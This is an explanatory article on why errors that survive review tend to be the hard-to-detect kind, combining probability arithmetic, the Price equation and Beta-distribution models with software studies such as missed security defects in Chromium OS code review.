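# Why errors that survive review are disproportionately the hard-to-detect kind

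## What review is and what it means for an error to survive it

Review is any check that people make on a piece of work before they accept it. An editor who reads a manuscript is reviewing it, and so is a programmer who runs tests on a new function or scans it with a tool for common mistakes. An error is anything wrong in the work, such as a false figure in a report or a bug in a program. No review finds every error. Reviewers remove the errors they can detect, so the ones that survive tend to be those that are harder to detect.

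Much of the evidence comes from software, where teams log the bugs they find and can run the same check twice on the same code. In code review, developers read a colleague's change before it joins the main program. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) traces the practice from the inspection meetings that Michael Fagan introduced in 1976, which had a moderator and assigned roles, to today's pull request, a proposed change that colleagues read and discuss online. Many teams now require automated tests to pass before a person reads the change, and AI tools write code and comment on it.

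Researchers in three fields worked out the underlying idea. In software reliability, early models for predicting how often a program will fail assumed that every repair improved the program by the same amount. Littlewood (1981), in *Stochastic Reliability-Growth*, and Littlewood and Sofer, in *A Bayesian Modification to the Jelinski-Moranda Software Reliability Growth Model*, questioned that assumption. In software testing, Boris Beizer wrote in 1990 about tests that find fewer new bugs the more often testers repeat them. In the statistics of mixed populations, Vaupel and Yashin (1985), in *Heterogeneity's Ruses*, studied groups whose highest-risk members die or leave first, so the survivors differ from the original group.

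### The stages of detection

An error can be found when the author checks the work, when someone else reads it, when someone tests it, or when people use it. The order varies by team, and some work is never tested.

| Stage | How the error comes to light | What "caught" means | What "survived" means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author's own check | The author rereads the work or tries it out | The author corrects it, usually leaving no record | It goes to the reviewer with everything else |
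| Reading by someone else | The reader sees the error itself | The reader reports it and the author corrects it | The reader approves the work with the error in it |
| Testing | The program misbehaves and somebody traces the cause | The team repairs it before release | Every test passes, or nobody notices the wrong output |
| Use | A user or another system gets a wrong result | Too late: the error has surfaced | It stays in the work and nobody knows |

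The International Software Testing Qualifications Board (ISTQB) examines new testers on its *CTFL Syllabus v4.0.1* (2024), which distinguishes a defect, something wrong in the work, from a failure, the program visibly doing the wrong thing. Readers find defects directly, while testers provoke failures and then have to work back to the defect. Some defects cause a failure every time the program reaches them, others only in particular circumstances, and some never do.

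A surviving error is one still present after review. If it is still there once people are using the work, it is also called an escape, and it surfaces when somebody discovers it. Survival is relative to a particular check, since the next day's tests may catch a bug that a reader missed.

The escape rate is the share of errors present at review that the review missed. If a chapter holds twenty errors when it reaches a copy-editor, and the copy-editor finds fifteen, the escape rate is 25%. In practice, the total number of errors is hard to know. A standard measure in ISTQB's *Standard Glossary of Terms used in Software Testing*, the defect detection percentage, divides the number of defects found at one level of testing by the number found there and by any means afterwards. It leaves out errors that nobody has found yet. Statisticians call this kind of gap censoring, and it makes a review look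 better than it was. If only two of the copy-editor's five misses have surfaced so far, the detection percentage is 88% when the true figure is 75%.

One way around the problem is to plant errors on purpose, called seeded errors, and measure what share of them reviewers find. Basili and Selby (1985), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, used some in an experiment with 32 professional programmers and 42 advanced students. The four small programs in the experiment contained 34 known faults, some made by the original programmers and others added by the experimenters. Because the experimenters knew the total, they could calculate the percentage each person found.

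### Detection probability

The detection probability of an error, written *p*, is the chance that one pass of a given review finds it. Wagner (2006), in *A Literature Survey of the Quality Economics of Defect-Detection Techniques*, uses the complement, the probability that technique A does not detect fault *i*, and calls it difficulty. Both probabilities depend on the error and the method, so describing an error as "hard to detect" is incomplete without naming the method.

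*Extra, Extra* (Bloch, 2006) describes a bug in binary search that shows why. Binary search is a standard way to find an entry in a sorted list. The program looks at the middle entry, discards the half that cannot contain the target, and repeats. To find the middle, it adds the positions of the two ends and halves the sum. The arithmetic is right on paper, but the computer stores the sum as a whole number that cannot exceed 2,147,483,647, and a larger sum wraps round to a negative number. The program then looks for an entry at a negative position and, in Java, stops with an error message.

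The list needs roughly a billion entries for that to happen. A tester who tries lists of ten, a thousand and a million entries will never see the failure, however often they repeat the tests. A reader who asks whether the sum can get too big may find the bug in seconds, since it sits on one short line, but most readers did not think to ask. Jon Bentley's textbook *Programming Pearls* presented the program with a proof that it was correct, and the bug went unnoticed there for two decades. Bloch's own version sat in the standard Java library for about nine years. So the bug had a high *p* only for readers who had the right question in mind, and its *p* was zero under any ordinary test.

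The same article contains an example of the reverse. One line of Bloch's printed listing lacks its closing semicolon. A person following the logic overlooks this, but a compiler, the tool that turns a program into runnable form, rejects it immediately. Dropping the "+ 1" from that line would be about as easy to overlook, but a test that searched a two-entry list for its second entry would then never finish.

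The trigger rate of an error, written λ, is how often it causes a visible failure per unit of use. It depends on the use as well as on the error. The binary search bug has a trigger rate of zero on lists of under a billion entries. On a list of 1.5 billion, it makes every search that heads into the upper half fail, which is about half of all searches if people look for all entries equally often. Nobody changed the faulty line in the years after the textbook appeared, but Bloch remarks that lists of this size, inconceivable at that time, were common at Google by 2006.

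Basili and Selby found the same dependence on method across whole classes of bug. Each participant used code reading, functional testing and structural testing, each on a different program. Functional testers devise tests from the specification without looking at the code, while structural testers aim to execute every statement in the program. Functional testers did better on control faults, which send the program down the wrong path, and code readers did better on interface faults, where one part of a program makes a wrong assumption about something outside itself. Wagner converts the results into miss rates of 33% for functional testers and 57% for code readers on control faults, and 69% and 53% on interface faults. Wagner knew of no other study that broke the results down this way, and the programs were small, so the finding that each method did better on a different class of fault deserves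 more trust than the exact percentages.

The experiment also showed that a test can provoke a failure and still not catch the error. Testers reported only 70.3% of the faults that were visible in the output. For a test, *p* is the chance that the test makes the error show multiplied by the chance that somebody then notices it.

Where *p* is at or near zero for a whole kind of error, the method has a blind spot, and repeating it does not help. ISTQB gives the example of unreachable code, which the program can never run. Tests cannot expose this code because they work by running the program, but a reader or a tool that scans the text can find it easily.

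### Latency and downstream consequences

Detection latency is the time from an error's introduction to its discovery. *Application-layer Fault-Tolerance Protocols* (2016) divides it into two parts. First, a fault can lie dormant until something activates it. Once active, it puts the system into a wrong state, which may go unnoticed until a failure appears or somebody detects it. For example, if a programmer writes a wrong rule for 29 February into a payroll program in the spring of 2025, the rule lies dormant until 2028, and wrong payslips may then go out for some weeks before an employee complains.

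The employee in that example never looks at the program. People often discover errors this way, when something that depends on the work fails and somebody traces the failure back. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues describe the mechanism for computer systems in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*. Suppose component B relies on component A. An input activates a dormant fault in A, and wrong values spread inside A until they reach its output. B then receives a wrong result, although B itself contains no mistake, and may pass the problem on to whatever relies on B. The binary search bug was discovered this way, after it broke somebody's program and the cause turned out to be in a library the program used.

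Many activated faults never cause a visible failure. A later step may overwrite the wrong value, a backup may compensate for it, or the program may never use it. A long period without complaints is therefore weak evidence that the work is sound, and even weaker if few people have used it in unusual ways.

Avižienis and colleagues state that most faults left in large, complex software after development are "elusive". Only rare combinations of internal conditions and outside requests trigger these faults, and engineers struggle to reproduce them. This is close to the idea that surviving errors are disproportionately hard to detect, but the paper is about definitions. It cites earlier work for the claim and gives no counts.

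### Share, number and harm

Filtering alone supports only the claim that hard-to-detect errors make up a larger share of the errors left after review. It doesn't show that there are more of them than before, or that they do more harm. People who talk about surviving errors tend to confuse these three claims.

Vaupel and Yashin imagine a food market where the price of tomatoes falls through the day because buyers take the best ones first, leaving mostly poor ones by evening. An anthropologist who sees the price fall wrongly guesses that tomatoes spoil quickly. The share of poor tomatoes has risen, but their number has not, since no tomato has got worse and nobody has brought any more.

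After review, hard-to-detect errors make up a larger share of the errors that remain than of those that went in, whether or not their number changes. This rise in share is called enrichment, and it requires only that detection probabilities differ. If every error had the same probability *p* of being detected, review would leave the mix unchanged, apart from luck. Because *p* depends on the review method as well as the error, so does enrichment. A round of reading leaves behind errors that are hard for readers to detect, some of which a test will easily catch.

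Review alone cannot increase the number of hard-to-detect errors, because it only removes errors. The number rises only if somebody adds more, which can happen when the team produces more work, its authors start making subtler mistakes, or a repair breaks something elsewhere. Repairs cause new errors often enough that testers routinely rerun old tests after a change, a practice called regression testing. Any of these may well happen alongside review, but each needs its own evidence.

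Harm is a separate quantity again. Wagner's cost model keeps the parts distinct. The expected future cost of the faults that a technique fails to find is

Σ θᵢ × πᵢ × cᵢ

where, for each fault *i*, θ is the chance that the technique misses it, π is the chance that it leads to a failure in the field, and c is the cost of the repair and of the failure's effects. Filtering favours the survival of errors with a high θ. It has no bearing on π or c unless those happen to go up or down with θ, and they can go either way. The binary search bug was almost impossible to find by testing, and for as long as lists stayed short it cost nobody anything. On the other hand, Wagner reports a comparison in which three bug-finding tools for Java detected 81% of the known defects across several projects but only 22% of the most severe ones. The bugs that got past those tools were worse than average, and it took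 a count of defects by severity to establish it.

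## How review changes the mix of errors

Suppose a document contains 100 errors when it reaches a reviewer. Eighty are easy for that reviewer to find, with a 90% chance of catching each one. The other 20 are hard, with a 10% chance each.

On average, the reviewer finds 72 of the easy errors and 2 of the hard ones, and the author corrects all 74. Eight easy errors and 18 hard ones remain. Hard errors made up 20% of the total before the review and make up 69% of it afterwards, although there are now two fewer of them. Their share rose only because most of the easy errors disappeared. (A real review would depart from these averages by chance, typically by two or three easy errors and one or two hard ones.)

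A second reviewer, exactly as good as the first, goes over the corrected document and finds about 7 of the 8 easy errors and 2 of the 18 hard ones, or 35% of the total. The first reviewer found 74%. The second reviewer's rate is lower because the remaining errors are harder to find, so comparing only the two percentages could make that reviewer seem careless. About 17 errors remain after the second pass, and 95% of them are hard. A third pass would catch 14% of those, and a fourth about 10%, which is the rate for hard errors alone.

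The same arithmetic turns up in marketing. Fader and Hardie (2010), in *Customer-Base Valuation in a Contractual Setting*, imagine a company with 10,000 subscribers. A third of them renew each year with probability 0.9 and the rest with probability 0.5. A subscriber who renews corresponds to an error that survives review, and one who cancels corresponds to an error that a reviewer catches. The company's renewal rate climbs from 63% in the first year to 80% in the fourth, though no subscriber has become any more loyal. Using Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, Fader and Hardie work out that a subscriber who has renewed four times has an 84% chance of belonging to the loyal group, up from 33% at the start. For an error that has survived one pass, the equivalent calculation is

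(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.18 / 0.26 = 0.69

which is the 69% from before. Fader and Hardie also show what it costs to ignore the effect: an accountant who applied one average renewal rate to everybody would undervalue this company's customers by 38%. In the review example, a team that expected the second pass to catch 74% again would predict about 7 remaining errors instead of 17.

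### The odds form

The change in mix is simplest to calculate with odds. Before review there are 20 hard errors to 80 easy ones, so the odds of hard to easy are 0.25. Each group shrinks to the fraction of it that the reviewer misses, so one pass multiplies the odds by

(1 − p_hard) / (1 − p_easy)

In the example this is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9, so the odds go from 0.25 to 2.25 after one pass and to about 20 after two.

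The multiplier is the same whatever the starting mix, but the share of hard errors left after review depends on that mix. If only 1 error in 100 were hard at the start, the same review would raise the hard share to 8% after one pass and 45% after two. Hard errors would then be heavily over-represented among the surviving errors but still a minority of them.

The multiplier depends only on the miss rates, so it can be large even when most people would call both kinds of error easy. With detection probabilities of 0.99 and 0.9, one pass multiplies the odds of the harder kind relative to the easier kind by 10. With probabilities of 0.1 and 0.001, the reviewer is a hundred times likelier to find the first kind, but the odds change by a factor of only 1.11, because nearly all errors of both kinds survive. Enrichment is strong when a review catches almost everything of one kind, and a cursory review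 hardly changes the mix. If the reviewer in the example were half as likely to detect each kind, with probabilities of 0.45 and 0.05, the hard share would be 30% instead of 69%. The weaker review would still be worse, because 63 errors would remain instead of 26.

After a single pass, a complete blind spot looks much like ordinary difficulty. If the twenty hard errors had a detection probability of zero instead of 0.1, the multiplier would be 10 instead of 9. After five passes, however, all twenty would remain, compared with about 12 at a probability of 0.1.

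### Why variance drives the effect

Real errors do not fall into two groups, so the general result lets each error have its own detection probability *p*, with mean μ and variance σ² across all the errors present. (Variance measures spread as the average squared distance from the mean.) The derivation takes four steps.

1. An error with detection probability *p* survives with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected share of errors that survive is 1 − μ.
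2. To get the average *p* among survivors, weight each error by its chance of surviving: E[*p*(1 − *p*)] / (1 − μ), where E stands for the average over all the original errors.
3. The top of that fraction is μ − E[*p*²]. By the definition of variance, E[*p*²] = μ² + σ², so the top equals μ(1 − μ) − σ².
4. Dividing by 1 − μ gives the mean detection probability of the survivors:

μ − σ² / (1 − μ)

In the example, μ is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, and σ² is 0.1024. The formula gives 0.74 − 0.1024 / 0.26, or about 0.35, which matches the second reviewer's result of finding 9 of the 26 errors.

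If every error has the same *p*, the variance is zero and the second term vanishes. With a detection probability of 0.74 for all 100 errors, the first pass still leaves 26, but those 26 are a fair sample of the originals, so a second pass also catches 74% of them. *The Nature of Selection* (Price 1995), written around 1971 by George Price, a chemist who turned to evolutionary theory, defines selection as taking different amounts of things in a way that is non-randomly related to some property of theirs. This definition excludes random selection, so a review that finds all errors equally often removes many of them without selecting among them.

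Variance cannot be negative, so the average detection probability of the surviving errors never rises. It falls whenever the probabilities differ, by an amount that depends on how widely they differ. Fader and Hardie compare two groups of customers who both leave at an average rate of 20% in the first year. In one group, nearly every customer's rate is close to 20%. In the other, most customers almost never leave and a minority leave almost at once. In the second year, 19% of the remaining customers leave in the first group and 5% in the second. The variances are about 0.008 and 0.12, and the formula gives both second-year rates.

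Fader and Hardie describe the spread with a polarisation index, φ, which runs from 0 when everyone is alike towards 1 when almost everyone is at one extreme or the other. In terms of the mean and variance, φ = σ² / (μ(1 − μ)). Substituting this into the formula above gives a mean of μ(1 − φ) for the survivors, so φ is the fraction by which the mean catch rate falls after one pass. It is 0.05 and 0.75 for the two groups of customers, and 0.53 for the 100 errors.

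There is good evidence that detection probabilities differ in real reviews. *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?* (2008) describes a test in which reviewers for the medical journal BMJ read papers that each contained nine major errors. On the first paper they found 2.58 of the nine on average, a mean detection probability of about 0.29. The error they detected most often in all three papers was a biased way of assigning patients to treatments. Over 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection found it, compared with fewer than 40% of the others.

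*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) compared statistical models of inspection on data from software professionals at NASA. The simplest model gives every defect the same detection probability. Others let the probability vary between defects, between inspectors or both. Briand and colleagues recommend a model in which it varies between defects, and they cite earlier work in which inspectors often sorted defects into easy and hard. The distinction matters here because differences between inspectors do not, on their own, raise the share of hard-to-detect errors among those that survive. If one inspector finds 80% of every kind of error and another finds 40%, the second leaves more errors behind, but neither changes the mix.

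Experiments with repeated inspection provide only limited evidence that review leaves a harder mix of errors. In *Investigating the effect of a second software inspection cycle*, Biffl, Halling and Kohle (2000) had 31 teams reinspect a requirements document after the defects found in the first round had been removed. Biffl, Freimut and Laitenberger (2001), also working with 31 teams, report that the second inspection brought significantly smaller benefits than the first, although most teams still had a net gain. Enrichment would produce this result, but so would having fewer defects left to find. Even if all 100 errors in the example had the same detection probability, the first pass would find 74 and the second would find 19. Only a fall in the percentage of remaining errors found would suggest a harder mix.

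### When survivors are more harmful

The same derivation works for any numerical attribute of an error, such as its age, its length in lines or the damage it does. Call the attribute *s*. Its average among the survivors is E[*s*(1 − *p*)] / (1 − μ), which rearranges to

E[s] − Cov(s, p) / (1 − μ)

Cov(*s*, *p*) is the covariance between the attribute and detection probability. It is positive if errors with a high *s* tend to be easier to find, negative if they tend to be harder, and zero if there is no such tendency on average. Setting *s* equal to *p* gives back the variance formula.

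Let *s* be the expected cost of leaving an error in the work. In Wagner's cost model, *s* is the chance of a failure, π, times the cost of that failure, c. The table applies three sets of costs, in arbitrary units, to the 100 errors.

| | Cost of each easy error | Cost of each hard error | Cov(s, p) | Average cost, before → after | Total cost, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard errors cost more | 1 | 5 | −0.512 | 1.8 → 3.8 | 180 → 98 |
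| Hard errors cost less | 5 | 1 | 0.512 | 4.2 → 2.2 | 420 → 58 |
| Cost unrelated to difficulty | half cost 1, half cost 5 | half cost 1, half cost 5 | 0 | 3 → 3 | 300 → 78 |

In all three cases, the share of errors that are hard to detect rises to 69%, and the total harm from errors falls. Review improves the document even where the average surviving error is twice as harmful as the average original error.

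Evolutionary biologists know this formula as part of the Price equation. Price wrote the change in an average under selection as Cov(*w*, *x*) / w̄, where *x* is the property of interest, *w* is the fraction of each item that gets through and w̄ is the average of *w*. For a review, *w* is 1 − *p*, which is where the minus sign comes from. Price also pointed out that selection can shift a property that nobody is selecting for. A prospector who picks ore samples by the glint of gold will also collect more silver if the two metals occur together, even without being able to recognise silver. In the same way, reviewers who don't consider how much harm each error does can still leave behind a more harmful or less harmful set of errors.

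Such a link can arise without one thing causing the other. For example, Hajduk, Walling and colleagues (2020), in *The 'algebra of evolution'*, applied the formula to 26 breeding seasons of records on superb fairy-wrens in Canberra. Around 40% of the young died in the four weeks after leaving the nest, and heavier nestlings were more likely to survive. But the researchers found no sign that genes for being heavy were associated with survival, which suggests that something else, such as conditions at the time of hatching, affected both. The same could happen to a software team if its most tangled code produced bugs that were both hard to spot and expensive. The surviving bugs would be more expensive than average, and the formula would give the right figure for them, but the team could not use it to decide whether to retrain its reviewers or untangle the code.

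The formula also cannot predict which row of the table a given team is in. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, stresses that the equation follows from definitions alone. Some critics have compared it to a footballer's explanation that the team will win by scoring more goals than the opposition. Gardner replies that such a definition is still worth having because it separates selection from everything else that can change an average.

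A covariance of zero also guarantees an unchanged average cost for only one pass. For example, if three equal groups of errors have detection probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 and costs of 1, 4 and 1, the covariance is zero and the average cost stays at 2 after the first pass. It drops to 1.7 after the second, because by then the middle group has shrunk much more than the hard-to-detect one. If cost is fully independent of detection probability, as in the last row of the table, the average stays the same after any number of passes.

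Errors can also change after the review. Gardner's full equation has a second term for this, the average change in the survivors. Vaupel and Yashin give an example in which the two terms cancel. In an imaginary species of fish, every individual gains weight between the ages of three and four, but the fatter ones die sooner, so the average weight stays the same. The terms can also have opposite signs for errors. In the second row of the table, review lowers the average damage from 4.2 to 2.2. If use of the product then grows until each remaining error does twice the damage, the average rises to 4.5, higher than before the review. The damage from the binary search bug grew in this way, because the bug was harmless until lists became long enough.

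### A continuous spread of probabilities

Two groups are convenient for arithmetic, but a smooth spread of detection probabilities is more realistic. The usual choice is the Beta distribution, a family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. It has two parameters, *a* and *b*, and its height at *p* is proportional to

pᵃ⁻¹ (1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹

Its mean is *a* / (*a* + *b*). An error with detection probability *p* survives *n* independent passes with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Multiplying the curve by that factor raises the second exponent by *n* and leaves the first alone, so the survivors follow another Beta distribution, with parameters *a* and *b* + *n*. Their mean detection probability is

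a / (a + b + n)

Fader and Hardie use the same expression for the rate at which customers leave, with *n* as the number of renewals so far.

When *a* and *b* are both 1, every value of *p* is equally common. The share of remaining errors caught then falls with each pass, even though no error becomes harder to find. The first pass catches half the errors, the second a third of the remainder, the third a quarter, and the tenth one in eleven.

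A Beta distribution with *a* = 0.65 and *b* = 0.23 has the same mean and variance as the 100 errors. It is U-shaped, with most errors either very easy or very hard to detect.

| Passes completed | Errors remaining, two groups | Next pass catches | Errors remaining, Beta | Next pass catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 74% | 100 | 74% |
| 1 | 26 | 35% | 26 | 35% |
| 2 | 17 | 14% | 17 | 23% |
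| 3 | 14.7 | 10% | 13.2 | 17% |
| 5 | 11.8 | 10% | 9.5 | 11% |
| 10 | 7.0 | 10% | 6.1 | 6% |

The two versions agree exactly on what the first two passes catch, because those results depend only on the mean and the variance. In later passes, the catch rate with two groups settles at 10%, the rate for the hard group. Under the Beta distribution it keeps falling towards zero, because some errors are always harder than the ones the last pass caught. A team that has reviewed its work only once or twice cannot tell from its catch rates which version is more accurate, so its forecasts for the tenth pass depend mostly on which one it chooses.

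### What the formulas assume

The results for a single pass assume only that each error has some probability of being detected, that the reviewer's catches are removed, and that no new errors appear. The results for repeated passes also assume that each error's probability stays fixed and that the passes are independent. Each of these assumptions can fail in practice.

Detection probabilities may change from one pass to the next. Suppose that each of 100 errors has a 0.74 probability of being detected on the first pass, but only 0.35 on the second because the reviewer is tired. The reviewer catches 74 errors and then 9, as in the original example, but with no enrichment. A falling catch rate can therefore reflect a harder mix of errors, a worse reviewer, or both. Marketing researchers face the same ambiguity, and Fader, Hardie and colleagues (2018), in *"How to project customer retention"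 revisited*, extend the Beta model so that each customer's probability of leaving can rise or fall over time.

Changing the review method can also reverse the rise in the share of hard errors. Suppose the second pass is a test that finds each "hard" error with probability 0.9 and each "easy" one with probability 0.1. It catches about 16 of the 18 hard errors and 1 of the 8 easy ones. Nine errors remain, compared with 17 after a second reading, and the hard share returns to 20%.

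Independence means that, for an error with a given *p*, missing it on one pass does not change the chance of missing it on the next. This fails completely when a team runs an identical automated test twice on unchanged code. The second run finds nothing new, so 26 errors remain, 69% of them hard, however often the team repeats the test. Reviewers who share training or habits are partly dependent, so together they miss more errors than the formulas predict. Dependence can also reduce the number of errors missed. Briand and colleagues note that inspectors who collaborate find more defects in common, while inspectors who specialise in different types find fewer in common. Two specialists can therefore remove more errors together than two independent generalists with the same individual catch rates.

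Catching an error does not always remove it. The author may overlook a comment, disagree with it or make a repair that does not work. If a fifth of the caught errors of each kind stay in the document, the probability that a review pass removes an error drops to 0.72 for easy errors and 0.08 for hard ones. About 41 errors then remain after one pass, and 45% of them are hard. That share is lower than it would be if every caught error were fixed, because most of the caught errors left in the document are easy ones.

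The 74 repairs that follow the first pass can also introduce errors. If one repair in ten does so, the document gains about 7. If these have the same mix as the originals, the document ends up with 33 errors, of which 58% are hard, so the new errors lower the share of hard errors that review had raised. But a hasty repair to somebody else's code may well produce subtler errors than ordinary writing does. If all the new errors are hard, the document contains 25 hard errors after the review, up from 20 before, although the total has still fallen by two-thirds.

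## What code review and testing let through

If the errors that survive review tend to be harder to detect, they should differ in kind from the errors that reviewers catch. Most projects cannot check this, because they log only the errors that someone has noticed. In *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?*, Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021) assembled records of security defects that reviewers caught and defects that they missed in Chromium OS, Google's open-source operating system, where every change goes through code review.

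### Security defects in Chromium OS

The study used a case-control design, which is common in medicine, where researchers compare people who have a disease with people who don't and look back for differences between them. Here the groups were 516 reviews in which a reviewer caught a security defect and 374 in which reviewers approved a change that contained one.

Paul and colleagues found the defects that reviewers caught by searching the comments in 404,878 reviews from 2011 to 2019 for 105 keywords such as "race", "overflow" and "leak". Two of them read the results and kept a case only if the code looked vulnerable and its author had admitted the problem or made the recommended change. They found the missed defects by tracing 239 security bugs that the project had later fixed back to the changes that introduced them. Some bugs came from several changes, so there are more reviews than bugs.

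They then sorted the defects using the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of security flaws. The table groups their counts for 512 caught defects and 353 missed ones.

| Kind of defect | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Synchronisation and race conditions | 182 (36%) | 23 (7%) |
| Failure to release a resource | 71 (14%) | 4 (1%) |
| Incorrect calculation | 65 (13%) | 17 (5%) |
| Use of a dangerous function | 53 (10%) | 0 |
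| Input validation | 9 (2%) | 72 (20%) |
| Access control | 8 (2%) | 58 (16%) |
| Use of an expired or released resource | 3 (1%) | 62 (18%) |
| All other kinds | 121 (24%) | 117 (33%) |

Defects involving input validation, access control or the use of expired resources make up about 4% of the caught defects and 54% of the missed ones. Synchronisation defects, in which parts of a program running at the same time interfere with one another, make up 36% of the caught defects but 7% of the missed ones.

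Paul and colleagues attribute the difference to how much a reviewer has to take in. Some C functions, such as strcpy, copy text without checking that it fits into the space set aside for it, and a reviewer can object to one on sight. Reviewers caught all 53 defects of this kind. It is much harder to spot a program using memory after releasing it, because the release and the later use may be far apart and the reviewer has to follow the memory through its whole lifetime. For input validation defects, where a program accepts data it should reject, Paul and colleagues think reviewers would need to run the code.

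Paul and colleagues arrived at this explanation by looking over the categories afterwards, and synchronisation fits it rather badly, since a reviewer often can't tell from a few lines whether two parts of a program can interfere. They infer that Chromium OS developers have a lot of expertise in synchronisation. If so, detection also depended on what the reviewers knew to look for, as it did with the binary search bug.

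Work by Yu and colleagues on other open-source projects supports this. According to *SeRe* (2026), a paper presenting a collection of security-related reviews, they found that reviewers frequently flagged race conditions and resource leaks but often missed SQL injection and cross-site scripting, two attacks that exploit unchecked input. *SecureReviewer* (2025) reports that fewer than 1% of the 430,000 review comments Yu's team analysed concerned security. Reviewers may miss these defects partly because they rarely look for them.

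### Why the counts are not detection rates

Paul and colleagues also give the percentage of each kind of defect that reviewers identified. For input validation, it is 11%, or 9 out of 81. The 81 defects come from two separate collections, so this percentage is not a detection probability, although the paper's wording encourages that reading. The number of caught defects depends on how well the keyword search worked, and the number of missed ones depends on how many fixed bugs the researchers could trace. If a better search had found twice as many caught defects of every kind, the figure for input validation would be 18 out of 90, or 20%, with no change in what reviewers did.

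Comparisons between kinds of defect are safer. For the three kinds that reviewers mostly missed, the odds of missed to caught are 192 to 20, or 9.6. For synchronisation defects, they are 23 to 182, or about 0.13. The ratio between these odds is about 76, and it would stay the same if every caught count doubled, because both odds would halve. Medical researchers report odds ratios from case-control studies for the same reason.

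The ratio is accurate only if the search found every kind of caught defect equally well, which is doubtful. The keywords included "race" and "deadlock", so a comment that names a synchronisation problem would usually turn up. But a reviewer who asks "what if this name is empty?" has raised an input validation problem without using any keyword. Paul and colleagues argue that the comments the search missed do not matter because they study only confirmed defects, but that holds only if the search missed all kinds at the same rate. Still, the search would have to be 76 times better at finding one group than the other to produce the whole difference, so the bias probably exaggerates the gap without creating it.

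Comparing 4% with 54% also overstates how much review changed the mix, because the defects present before review include both those caught and those missed. The share before review depends on what fraction of all defects the reviewers caught, which the study does not measure. If they caught 30%, the three kinds made up about 39% of defects before review and 54% afterwards. If they caught 90%, the share rose from 9% to 54%.

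### How much inspections and tests catch

Published catch rates vary widely. In the studies Wagner collected, inspections found between 8.5% and 92.7% of the defects present, with a mean of 34% and a median of 30%. Tests found between 7.2% and 89%, with a mean of 50% and a median of 47%. The medians are rough guides because many of the papers didn't report their sample sizes, so Wagner gave every result equal weight, whether it came from a single experiment or was already an average.

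The share of errors that a review catches limits how much it can change the mix of those that remain. A review that catches 30% of errors leaves 70%, so the share of a kind it never catches can grow by a factor of at most 1 / 0.7, or 1.43. With a catch rate of 90%, the limit is a factor of 10. A typical single inspection thus leaves a mix that still resembles the original, and a strong shift requires either an unusually thorough review or several checks in a row. Wagner quotes a rule of thumb from the software consultant Capers Jones that well-planned tests by a professional group can catch more than 35% of defects at each stage and more than 80% over the whole series. At 80%, the limit is a factor of 5.

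Catch rates vary widely partly because researchers disagree about what counts as a defect. In *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, Mäntylä and Lassenius (2009) classified everything that reviewers found in nine reviews at a software company and 23 by groups of students. About 75% of the 759 findings had no effect on what the program visibly did. These were problems such as uninformative names, wrong comments and misplaced functions, which make code harder to understand and change. In the company's reviews, only about 20% of the findings were functional defects, which could make the program fail. Findings in neither category were false alarms.

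The 75% covers only the defects that reviewers caught, so it doesn't measure how many functional defects they missed. Testing before the reviews also affected the figure. The developers and students had already removed some functional defects this way, but tests can't expose problems such as unhelpful names. Even so, a review with many comments is poor evidence that the reviewers caught many bugs, because most of the comments may be about something else.

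Statistics on escaped bugs also never include missed defects that only affect readability, because users don't report badly named variables. Escape counts and review findings therefore cover rather different sets of errors, and dividing one by the other gives a meaningless number.

### Defects that no single file shows

Paul and colleagues inferred afterwards that some defects had gone unnoticed because seeing them required wide context. Sharma (2026), in *The Defect Is in the Arithmetic Between the Files*, measured how much context is needed to find certain defects in software that takes payments. When such a program crashes and restarts, it repeats its most recent work, so it may send the same charge twice. The payment provider guards against this by storing a key that arrives with each charge and ignoring any later charge with the same key. But it stores each key for only a limited time.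 If the program stays down for longer than that, the provider treats the repeated charge as new and the customer pays twice.

To spot this error in advance, a reader has to compare how long the provider keeps a key with how old a charge can be when the program resends it. The first figure is in the provider's documentation, but the reader has to work out the second from several settings in different files.

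Sharma gives an example of a related defect in a program that saves its progress every 60 seconds and takes 30 seconds to restart. The operators' handbook records a 45-minute outage, so an open transaction has to survive for 46.5 minutes, but a setting in another file cancels it after 15 minutes. That is the default, and like the other numbers, it looks reasonable when read on its own.

Sharma generated 630 versions of such software, most with a deliberate defect, and wrote a tool to check them. Of the tool's 515 findings, 245 needed only one file, 60 needed two and 210 needed three. The findings that needed three files were all about durations. The most informative single file was enough for only 35 of the 305 findings about durations.

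Testers can find these defects by stopping the program and restarting it, but only if they leave it down for long enough. In Sharma's simulation, a tester who tried outages of up to five minutes found 15% of the duration defects, however many times the test ran. With outages of up to half an hour, the tester found 59%, and finding them all required outages of up to 12 hours. Like the testers who tried binary search only on short lists, this tester misses defects because of an assumption about how people will use the program.

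Sharma chose which defects to plant, and no human reviewer took part. The 210 out of 515 therefore reflects that choice and is weak evidence of how common such defects are in real payment systems. The study does show that somebody who reads one file at a time cannot find these defects, however carefully they read.

### Bugs found before and after release

Two larger comparisons use real bugs. In *An industrial study on the differences between pre-release and post-release bugs*, Rwemalika, Kintis and colleagues examined 37 Java projects at a bank. They compared 250 fixes for bugs that reached production with 3,623 fixes for bugs that the bank's own checks had caught. About 82% of the post-release bugs were omissions, which developers fixed by adding the missing code.

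Tests designed from the code are known to be weak at catching omissions. Teams often judge their tests by coverage, the share of existing lines that the tests run, and missing code doesn't lower that figure. Reviewers have a similar problem, because they tend to focus on the code in front of them. Many of the missed defects in Chromium OS were probably omissions too, since a failure to validate input or control access often means that a check is missing.

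The bank's post-release fixes came in chunks about twice as large as those before release, and 67% of them touched configuration files, compared with 46% of the earlier fixes. Yet most of the code changes stayed within one part of the program. Rwemalika and colleagues conclude that unit tests, which exercise one small part at a time, could be adequate for such bugs. Defects spread over several files, like those in the payment software, were the exception.

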